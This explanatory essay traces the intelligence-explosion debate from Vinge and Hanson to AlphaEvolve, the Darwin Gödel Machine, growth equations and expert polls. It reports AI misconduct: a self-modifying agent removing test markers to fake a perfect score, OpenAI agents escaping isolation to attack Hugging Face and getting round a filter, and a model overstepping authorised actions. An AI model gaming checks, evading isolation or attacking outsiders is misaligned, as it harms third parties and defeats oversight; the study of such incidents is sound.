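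In the early 2000s, the changes that researchers could easily make to a program usually made it worse, and changes that were certain to improve it were practically impossible to find. A mathematical design supported Premise 3, but there was very little experimental evidence for it.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models made trial and error much more effective. Eurisko edited code blindly, while a model trained on millions of human-written programs can propose changes that usually make sense, even to long and complicated code. This deals with the problem that Lenat and Brown described, though not through a better set of slots.

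AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-multiplication method, combines this with automatic selection like Koza's. In 2025, DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer for about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. It also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

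One result did feed back into AI. AlphaEvolve achieved an average speedup of 23 percent in an operation used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. The operation was only a small part of the work, so Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve had improved the process that makes its own successors, as premise 3 requires, but the gain was small, and engineers had chosen the target and written the test.

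The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, modifies its own code. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces proofs with experiments. It begins as a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads records of its failures on programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its code. The system then tests the new version. It keeps an archive of working versions, including some that score badly, because a poor version may lead to a good one.

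After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. On another test, with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 percent. The agents had, for example, given themselves better editing tools and begun to produce several solutions and choose among them. Some of the gains carried over when the researchers substituted a different language model.

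The researchers also tested two restricted versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could not use their improved skills to modify themselves. The other kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Both did worse than the full system. The first result matters more here because it suggests that becoming better at programming also made the agents better at self-improvement. This is a small piece of experimental evidence for premise 4, and such evidence hardly existed in 2000.

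However, the agents improved only the tools and instructions around their language model, which never changed. Most of their ability came from that model, which a company had trained at great expense. One agent also repeated H59's trick when the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tests that they had not run. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

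### Training code and research questions

Anthropic has used the same kind of task to test successive versions of Claude. The model receives working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and must make it run as fast as possible without spoiling the result. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Anthropic's best model at the time achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

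This improves a training process, though not Claude's own. The figures come from Anthropic and depend on how inefficient the starting code was. A speed-up as large as the one on a small model may not be possible for a large model, because engineers have already spent years refining the code that trains it. Nor can anyone repeat a 52-fold gain on the same program, because most of the waste is gone. The comparison between the two dates is more informative than either number, because it shows that models became much better in less than a year at a job AI researchers do. Whether this makes whole companies faster depends on the rest of their work.

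All these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment on research that has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been in the model's training text. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the agents' research and rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

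Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have worked on a question for months may be hard to please. But the result is consistent with the other experiments. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of bad ideas because a test rejects them within minutes or hours. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide whether a finding is true and worth having. The agents in this case could do the rest of the work, but they couldn't convince the people who knew the subject best.

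## Growth curves, diminishing returns and social response

Machines that can do AI research might still improve slowly if each advance is harder to find than the last. People might also restrict them before losing control of them. The economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Theodore Modis doubted premise 4 of the runaway argument, that the gains would compound. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and his colleague Paul Duguid disputed premise 5, that nobody could stop or steer the result.

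### Hanson's challenge to Vinge

In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, to comment on Vinge's singularity. Thirteen did so (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate, open to anyone, followed on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed technologies that might transform human beings.

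Hanson expected machine minds within a century, including copies of human brains running on fast computers, but he doubted that a runaway would be as fast as its supporters predicted. Many of them pictured a machine engineer redesigning itself to be 1 percent cleverer, doing the next redesign sooner because it is cleverer, and so on without end. Hanson argued that this works only if every 1 percent is as easy to find as the last, and people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study eventually add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Computers had made chip designers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the designs had become harder too.

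On the mailing list, Hanson added that growth is social. People improve by trading and copying one another's ideas, so a whole economy improves together, mostly through many small steps. To pull far ahead of everyone else, a single AI system would need a long run of large, easy improvements that nobody else had found. Ten years later, in *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagined a company that makes tools for making better tools and keeps its main improvements to itself. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In a later version of the scenario, which Muehlhauser quotes, one small team and its AI become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, including other people's AI systems.

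Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, replied that history was no guide because evolution had improved the human brain from outside, whereas his machine would improve itself. He also thought that AI had advanced through a few big wins, such as Eurisko. Hanson (1998) answered in *Singularity* that, if so, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He added that Eurisko's creator, Lenat, had drawn the opposite lesson from it and went on to collect millions of small facts for Cyc.

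Later events fit neither man's view well. The transformer was a big win, but Google published the design and its rivals soon adopted it, so it improved systems across the field rather than just one company's.

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky had also published a calculation that makes a runaway look almost inevitable. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that computers then take over the research. After each doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long:

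2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky calculated that the speed would be infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 but the doubling time had not fallen to match, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip researchers to halve it (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998, a selection of the posts). He asked whether anyone had figures on this. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next and saw no reason why the loop should become explosive.

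Hanson also compared computing with economic growth. Growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. The programmer Hal Finney had a good answer to the second point. He thought computers still did too little of the world's thinking for their effect to show. Hanson replied that even if computing power determined the pace of everything, the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

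When Hanson wrote *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), the world economy was taking almost twenty years to double. He estimated from historical trends that it might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about a century and a half. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), he reported that in a simple model, machines able to replace workers could make growth ten or more times as fast, while wages might fall as quickly as the price of computers. He expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, not just in a single machine.

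### Vinge's answer

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge wrote at length about another objection, that there was no reason to think people could never understand superhuman minds. He said almost nothing about improvements getting harder. He still expected a fast transition, mainly because of his 1993 argument about the speed of computer simulations.

Yet in his answer to a different commentator, Vinge described an extreme case of diminishing returns, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every doubling of that power adds the same amount. Making a computer a million times as powerful takes about 20 doublings, so it would raise that limit by only about 20 equal steps. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, but when he ranked the possible futures, he put a failure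 to manage complicated software second, behind a very fast takeoff.

Vinge also said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers kept designing large systems by exact methods, but that the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological ones. Training neural networks fits the description of unpredictable, biological methods fairly well, so on this point events have gone the way he thought they would before a runaway.

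Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come. Hanson made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky, writing that somebody had to define "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" precisely before anyone could argue about them.

### What the exponent decides

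One equation makes the disagreement precise:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is the ability of AI systems at AI research, dA/dt is how fast that ability rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p measures how strongly a gain in ability affects the speed of further gains. Better machines get more research done, which raises p, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which lowers it.

If p is 1, ability grows exponentially. If p is between 0 and 1, each year still brings a larger gain than the last, but the percentage growth falls. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the equation ability becomes infinite on a definite date. In Yudkowsky's calculation p is 2, because he assumed that research speeds up in proportion to ability and that every doubling is equally hard.

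For any p other than 1, with A equal to 1 at the start, the solution is:

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

With k at 0.1 a year, ability develops as follows:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Vinge agreed that he had never meant machine ability would. A shortage of chips or electricity would stop its growth first. But even with the same starting ability and initial pace, a world in which machines improve fourfold in twenty years is very different from one in which they improve 400-fold in nineteen.

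Nobody could measure p in 2000. Machines did hardly any AI research, so there were no data on how their ability affected the speed of that research. There was also no agreed unit for A. Hanson proposed the income a thinker could earn by solving real problems, while Kurzweil counted calculations per second. Even with a perfect unit, the curves would have been hard to tell apart early on, because the highest and lowest in the table differ by only about 14 percent after five years.

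Economists have since supplied the kind of figures Hanson asked for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold in that time, and two million to the power 0.2 is about 18. So the percentage gain from a given amount of research fell in inverse proportion to the 0.2 power of the transistor count. With a constant number of human researchers, p is then 0.8, and progress slows as Hanson said.

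If the chips themselves did the research, however, the research effort would grow with their power. In the simplest case, this raises the exponent by 1, to 1.8. Hanson's examples show that improvements get harder to find, but a runaway is still possible if the difficulty grows more slowly than the machines' ability to cope with it. The simplest case also overstates how much the research would speed up, because a thousand copies of one researcher would often duplicate one another's work, and a fast thinker would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

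### Modis and the S-curve

Modis thought he could see the slowdown in history. Many things grow exponentially at first, then slow as they approach a limit. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they use up their food, and a graph of their numbers looks like a stretched S. In the logistic function, the usual formula for such a curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At 1 percent of the limit, that rate is still 99 percent of its original value, so early data look almost exactly exponential. Halfway to the limit, the rate has fallen by half.

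In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of turning points between the big bang and the present from various scientific sources. He treated the turning points as equally important and used the time between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve, and preferred the logistic one because of the quality of the fit and "common sense". On that curve, the rate of change was already at its peak.

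Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) calls this a "cascade of S-curves". Modis, who had studied such cascades himself, replied in *There will be no singularity* (2011) that slow periods come between the curves, and ruled out runaway exponential trends before the middle of the century.

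The history of computer chips partly supports each of them. In the mid-2000s processors stopped getting much faster at doing one thing after another, because higher speeds made them too hot. This caused a lull for ordinary programs. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and graphics chips designed for video games proved good for training neural networks. For AI, the new technology replaced the old with hardly a pause, as Kurzweil had predicted.

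Modis later checked his forecast against twenty more years of data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he wrote that the exponential curve would have put major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one in about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expected the next between 2050 and 2052. By his count, a milestone had therefore come at least eight years earlier than he had forecast from the logistic curve.

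The result depends heavily on what one counts as a milestone. Somebody who thinks the iPhone of 2007 was a major one could say that the exponential curve passed its first test. Modis knew that outsiders doubted this sort of work. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalled that the BBC programme *Horizon* had considered even his own publications "too speculative".

Modis's general point about limits is sound, but it does not rule out a runaway. Machine ability must level off somewhere, but that could be far above human ability. It is hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where the limit is, so Modis had to rely on the history of the universe to argue that we had already reached the steepest part.

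### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers now have some evidence about p. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. If software more than doubles whenever research effort doubles, AI systems doing all the research would add more than enough effort for the next doubling, and p would be above 1. The paper concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

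That supports Good and Vinge, but it relies on counting researchers, who also had far more computing power for their experiments each year. If those experiments produced much of the progress, faster thinking alone would achieve less than the figures suggest, and better software does not by itself produce more chips.

Anthropic has tried to measure the change directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration. These results are consistent. Suppose that Claude did its 26 percent in no time at all and that everything else took as long as before:

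1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The work as a whole would go only 35 percent faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work or speed up the part that people still lead.

Other measurements don't show an explosion either. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, on which the best models gained about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Progress had sped up earlier in 2024, long before AI systems led any noticeable share of the research at Anthropic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

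This steady progress is also becoming more expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. Hanson would have expected these rising costs, and he would not have been surprised by the competition either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each launched or announced a leading model in September 2026, and none of them is far ahead of the others.

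Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He may be right even if the feedback is weak, with p well below 1, because the loop exists as soon as AI systems help to build their successors. Claude's share of the research rose within a few months, and the three curves in the table look much the same in their early years. The evidence so far favours Hanson, but it comes from the period when his view and Vinge's are hardest to tell apart.

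### Brown and Duguid's tunnel

Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2000) replied within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused him of tunnel vision, by which they meant focusing so closely on a technology that one overlooks the governments, courts, markets and protesters around it. Forecasters with this habit count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. Optimists and pessimists make the same mistake of assuming that the technology alone determines what happens.

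Their main example was nuclear power. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of the reply, quotes the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat people's homes and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would drive their cars. He expected cities and social classes to disappear as a result. As late as 1974, experts forecast 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but there were only about 100. Campaigners, regulators, worried neighbours and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had greatly slowed the industry's growth.

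Genetically modified crops were a more recent case. In the late 1990s the companies behind them seemed unstoppable, but they soon faced boycotts, lawsuits and new regulations. Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with crops that StarLink had contaminated. One supporter told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

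He was wrong about genetically modified crops. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes them, counted about 44 million hectares in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. Protest kept them out of most European fields but didn't stop farmers in the Americas from planting them. The nuclear example is also limited, because a reactor in a car would need very heavy shielding, so Langer's prediction would have failed even without protests. Power stations are large, expensive and easy to inspect, but several countries acquired nuclear weapons during the same decades despite treaties. People slowed a technology where it was visible and unprofitable, but had much less success where governments wanted a military advantage.

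Brown and Duguid drew a lesson about exponential growth from Thomas Malthus. Malthus thought that population doubled every 25 years while food production grew by a fixed amount over the same period. After 200 years, the population would be 256 times as large and the food supply only nine times. In fact, the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Brown and Duguid wrote in 2000 that warnings like his had helped to prevent the disasters they described. But in 2001 they attributed the outcome to better farming and the smaller families of city life, neither of which owed much to his warning. They also blamed his forecast for the cruelty of the Poor Laws, and worried that exaggerated fears of technology might lead to the loss of civil liberties.

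Joy most feared things that copy themselves. Brown and Duguid answered that copying depends on the surroundings. For example, an Australasian seaweed was spreading across the floor of the Mediterranean because the habitat suited it and had no predators, whereas a virus that kills its host too quickly destroys its own means of reproduction. People can change the surroundings, as they did by introducing sanitation, and they can disconnect a computer from a network. Brown and Duguid expected artificial replicators to start out weak and to need carefully controlled conditions, which would make them easier to contain.

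### What they said about robots

Brown and Duguid's views on machines have held up less well than their views on society. They thought software agents would complement people, because agents were good at sorting data and bad at judgement. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language or common sense. They thought robots' largest handicap was their lack of a social life. In their view, artificial life would not threaten society at least until machines could do things like enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or organise a cartel.

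Brown and Duguid probably chose these examples because they sounded absurd. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had been more persuasive than champion debaters. In August METR reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test in July, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not have the laws and unions of a society in Brown and Duguid's sense, but they were organised enough to break into the company.

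The response to the attack supports their other argument, that the networks that spread a threat would also help people trace it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and METR and another outside group investigated.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI then used the brakes that Joy had said did not exist. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got round a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved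 tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to agents' earlier probing of US government websites. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Vinge had expected competition to make this sort of restraint impossible, but the companies did pause for a few weeks at a time. They decided for themselves when to stop and restart, whereas much of the restraint in Brown and Duguid's examples came from regulators and protesters. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run, although it had classed the model's hacking abilities as critical. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without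 a significant lead over its competitors.

In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord cannot be enforced in court. The European Union had already postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

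Financial incentives also favour continued AI development, unlike in the case of nuclear power. American utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because they cost too much to build. On 29 September, days after the training pause began, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Brown and Duguid took for granted that people would have time to respond. Opponents of nuclear power had decades, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents. How much time people will have depends on p. If a government starts work on a law in year 15 of the table and finishes in year 19, it will face machines about a quarter better than the ones it set out to regulate if p is 0.5, and 25 times better if p is 1.5.

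## What computing researchers said at meetings and in polls

Nobody knew in 2000 whether machines could speed up their own improvement, so many people relied on the opinions of AI researchers. Expert opinion can be good evidence even when the experts can't explain it, but only if they have learned from many earlier cases. AI researchers had no such cases, because nobody had built a machine with human abilities, let alone watched one improve itself.

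### The Stanford symposium

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), organised the Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000. Kurzweil's and Moravec's books read like science fiction to him, but both men had excellent credentials and reviewers had accepted most of their technical claims. He asked eight speakers whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. They were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, Koza, John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, and the astronomer Frank Drake, who searched for signals from other civilisations. An attendee put the audience at 700 to 800 in Ceptual Institute's report *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*

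Holland was the firmest sceptic. According to Craig Kaplan's notes, which Ceptual Institute also published, he said that a lizard's problems are much more complicated than chess or Go. A chess program starts with an exact position and a fixed set of legal moves, whereas a lizard has to work out from its senses what is happening around it and may be eaten if it takes too long. Holland also denied that software was becoming twice as effective every 18 months, or even close to that. When he asked Kurzweil why he thought software followed something like Moore's law, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools. Holland compared AI with fusion power, on which billions of dollars had been spent over five decades without success because, he believed, the theory wasn't good enough.

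The remark about the lizard remains accurate, since machines now beat everyone at Go but robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. Engineers have since built language models without a good theory of intelligence, so the comparison with fusion no longer holds.

Kelly thought replacement unlikely for a different reason. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, the version of his answer on his blog, The Technium, he argued that new species usually find a new niche instead of replacing old ones, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. This partly answers Moravec's story of the South American marsupials, but people have wiped out many species while finding their own niche. Kelly did expect robots to leave human control, and he compared them to children, whom parents should train well and then let go.

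The speakers argued most about relinquishment. Merkle said a ban would keep people ignorant of the technology, leave it in the hands of criminals and prevent it from saving lives. Moravec thought the technology was too easy to develop for a ban to work. Holland preferred the approach he associated with the Manhattan Project, in which official bodies discuss the dangers and try to prevent any mistake too big to recover from. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up developing computers, but before the end he conceded that developing everything without restraint was probably naive.

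Nobody on the panel argued that machine intelligence was impossible. Hofstadter admitted that he had chosen the speakers to ensure this, because he didn't want to spend the day debating whether a machine could be conscious. A panel with Searle, Penrose or Dreyfus on it would have looked far more divided, so the speakers' agreement on premise 1 of the runaway argument is no evidence for it. But the selection makes Holland's doubts more interesting, because he accepted that machines could be intelligent and had spent his career on programs that adapt, yet still didn't believe the predicted dates.

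### Brooks and the missing ingredient

Rodney Brooks had told Lanier on Edge that people are not fundamentally different from machines, and he argued this at length in *Flesh and Machines* (2002). He held that the body is a mass of molecules that interact according to rules, and that nothing in principle therefore prevents engineers from building a robot with human intelligence and emotions.

But Brooks was puzzled that robots and simulated creatures, including his own, never seemed as alive as real animals. In *Nature* in 2001 he gave four possible explanations. Researchers might have got a few settings wrong, made their creatures' surroundings too simple, or lacked computing power, or their models of biology might be missing something nobody had thought of. He took this last possibility seriously. The missing element might be a mathematical idea that was still undiscovered, as computation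 had been before Turing. He didn't mean a soul or a quantum process like Penrose's.

His list helps to show what the forecasts depended on. Moravec could read the date of human-level machines off a graph if computers were simply too slow, but not if an idea was missing. For language, more computing power and data, together with one new network design, supplied most of what was missing, but the question is still open for robots.

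Brooks did not expect a takeover, because he thought people would build robotic parts into their bodies and so stay ahead of pure robots. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 he wrote that machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, under ordinary economic and social pressures, so the singularity would be a period rather than an event. This amounts to denying premise 4, but it is more a forecast than an argument, since he didn't show why the feedback would stay weak.

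Brooks did know how robots reach the market. Moravec had told the Stanford audience about plans for home vacuuming robots that would use about 1,000 MIPS and take a three-dimensional snapshot of the room every second. He compared their intelligence to a guppy's. The Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot started selling in 2002, had a tiny fraction of that computing power and no map of the room, and it turned round when it bumped into things.

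In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every year since. Few people on either side of the dispute have made predictions that are so easy to check. He predicted, for example, that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

### Bringsjord's dissection of Joy

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, examined Joy's reasoning about robots step by step in a 2005 lecture and a later article. He accepted that the future might be dark, but said nobody could know this from Joy's arguments.

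Bringsjord reprinted a passage in which Kaczynski considers two cases, and called it fallacious. If machines make all their own decisions, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity is at their mercy. If people keep control, a small elite will run the machines and no longer need anyone else. Bringsjord answered the first case by proposing that programmers could build a robot that acts only after proving, in a formal logic of duties and permissions, that the action is allowed. People would then know which actions the robot would never take, even if they could not predict its next one.

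The proposal works only if somebody can write down the rules and an adequate description of the robot's surroundings, and Dreyfus thought nobody could do that for everyday life. Bill Hibbard, who later answered Searle, objected in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that an intelligent machine has to learn a model of the world from experience, and he expected that model to override any ethics expressed directly in logic. He also complained that Bringsjord had raised Joy's concerns only to rebut them, and that the symposium neglected practical problems such as nearly universal unemployment.

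Bringsjord also objected that Joy and Moravec treated a person as software that can move to another body. Like Searle, he saw no guarantee that a person's inner life would survive the move. But this objection has little to do with Joy's fear, because a robot doesn't need to contain a person to be dangerous.

In a footnote, Bringsjord tried out a new argument against the idea that thinking is computation. If the idea were true, the worldwide effort to make computers think, which began in 1950, should succeed after some number of years. He had often asked believers how many years of failure would make them doubt it, and none had given him a number. He chose 50 himself, because no machine could yet talk as well as a sharp toddler. He was right to ask for a number, but fluent conversation took a little over 70 years. He had said his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

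He concluded that we should fear what people may do with robots, not the robots themselves. Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime had argued much the same in *Just Another Artifact* (1998). They wrote that exaggerated hopes and fears distract people from AI's real dangers, which were those of factories, advertising and weapons, all of which people misuse through carelessness or malice. In 2000 Bryson proposed, partly as a joke, a league of programmers with the slogan "Robots Won't Rule". Carelessness would include OpenAI's failure to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, although nobody had told those agents to attack.

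### A poll at Dartmouth and a panel at Asilomar

In 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that founded their field. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quotes the founders' conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In an informal poll at AI@50, 41 percent said computers would take more than 50 years to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41 percent said they never would.

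These figures come from the *AI@50 Survey* page by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. The original record is no longer online, and nobody seems to know how many people answered. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, pointed out that many of them were probably students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. On that reading, a follower of Searle could answer "never" and still expect Good's ultraintelligent machine. The poll suggests that doubt was common even at a conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, but it provides little evidence about runaway AI.

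The best-known professional verdict came three years later, from a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs, many of them leaders of the field. The members discussed the topic by email and phone for months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

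Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report doesn't give those reasons or record a vote. Some members wanted more work on defining "intelligence explosion", so the panel was sceptical about something it had not clearly defined. Hanson had made a similar complaint about Vinge's singularity.

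In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for moving genes between organisms, and they were in a hurry because the experiments had already begun. Horvitz and Selman saw no such urgency in AI, where progress had been "relatively graceful" and, according to the researchers themselves, somewhat disappointing. Like Kurzweil, the panel apparently extrapolated from a past trend, but from a slower one than he used.

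The panel dealt better with less dramatic dangers. One group of its members warned that malicious software might someday learn and reason about its victims, and recommended starting work on defences before any criminal tried it. The panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complicated systems will do.

### Researchers who changed their minds

About five years after Asilomar, Selman's slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, described a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed this mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Earlier work on planning and reasoning had assumed a description of the surroundings, which machine perception could now supply. Selman took the success of neural networks as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been the bottleneck, since their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several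 orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that researchers had not predicted this success and that many had moved away from neural networks.

That admission weakens the 2009 verdict. The panel's members knew the field as well as anyone, but many experts had given up on the method that transformed it. Selman still listed common sense as an important unknown. His example, a ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", was the same kind of problem as the Winograd questions, which language models learned to answer within a few years.

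Hofstadter's change of mind was more painful. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. He told the Stanford audience about David Cope's composing program, whose pieces listeners took for human work. Even so, when *IEEE Spectrum* asked well-known technologists about the singularity in 2008, he doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, answered "never" and said he didn't know why he felt that way. As late as June 2022, Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, a language model that answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, did not understand what it was saying.

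A year later he said in an interview that AI frightened him and might soon leave people far behind. He gave two main reasons. One goal after another that he had thought distant had fallen, from chess and Go to translation and conversation. He had also believed that thought requires loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, but networks whose signals run in only one direction were now doing things that looked like thinking. (A language model does read each word it has just produced before choosing the next, which is a loop of a sort.)

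Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a digital network can learn different things and share them immediately, which brains cannot do.

To their credit, these researchers explained what had changed their minds. But nearly everything they cited was a new ability of machines, which bears on premise 2. Hinton's point about copying also bears somewhat on premise 4, because it suggests a way for AI research to grow quickly, but none of the researchers had yet seen machines' gains compound.

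### What the polls measure

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports on the fourth round. In December 2024 the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. One question was when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers have moved as follows:

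| Survey | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

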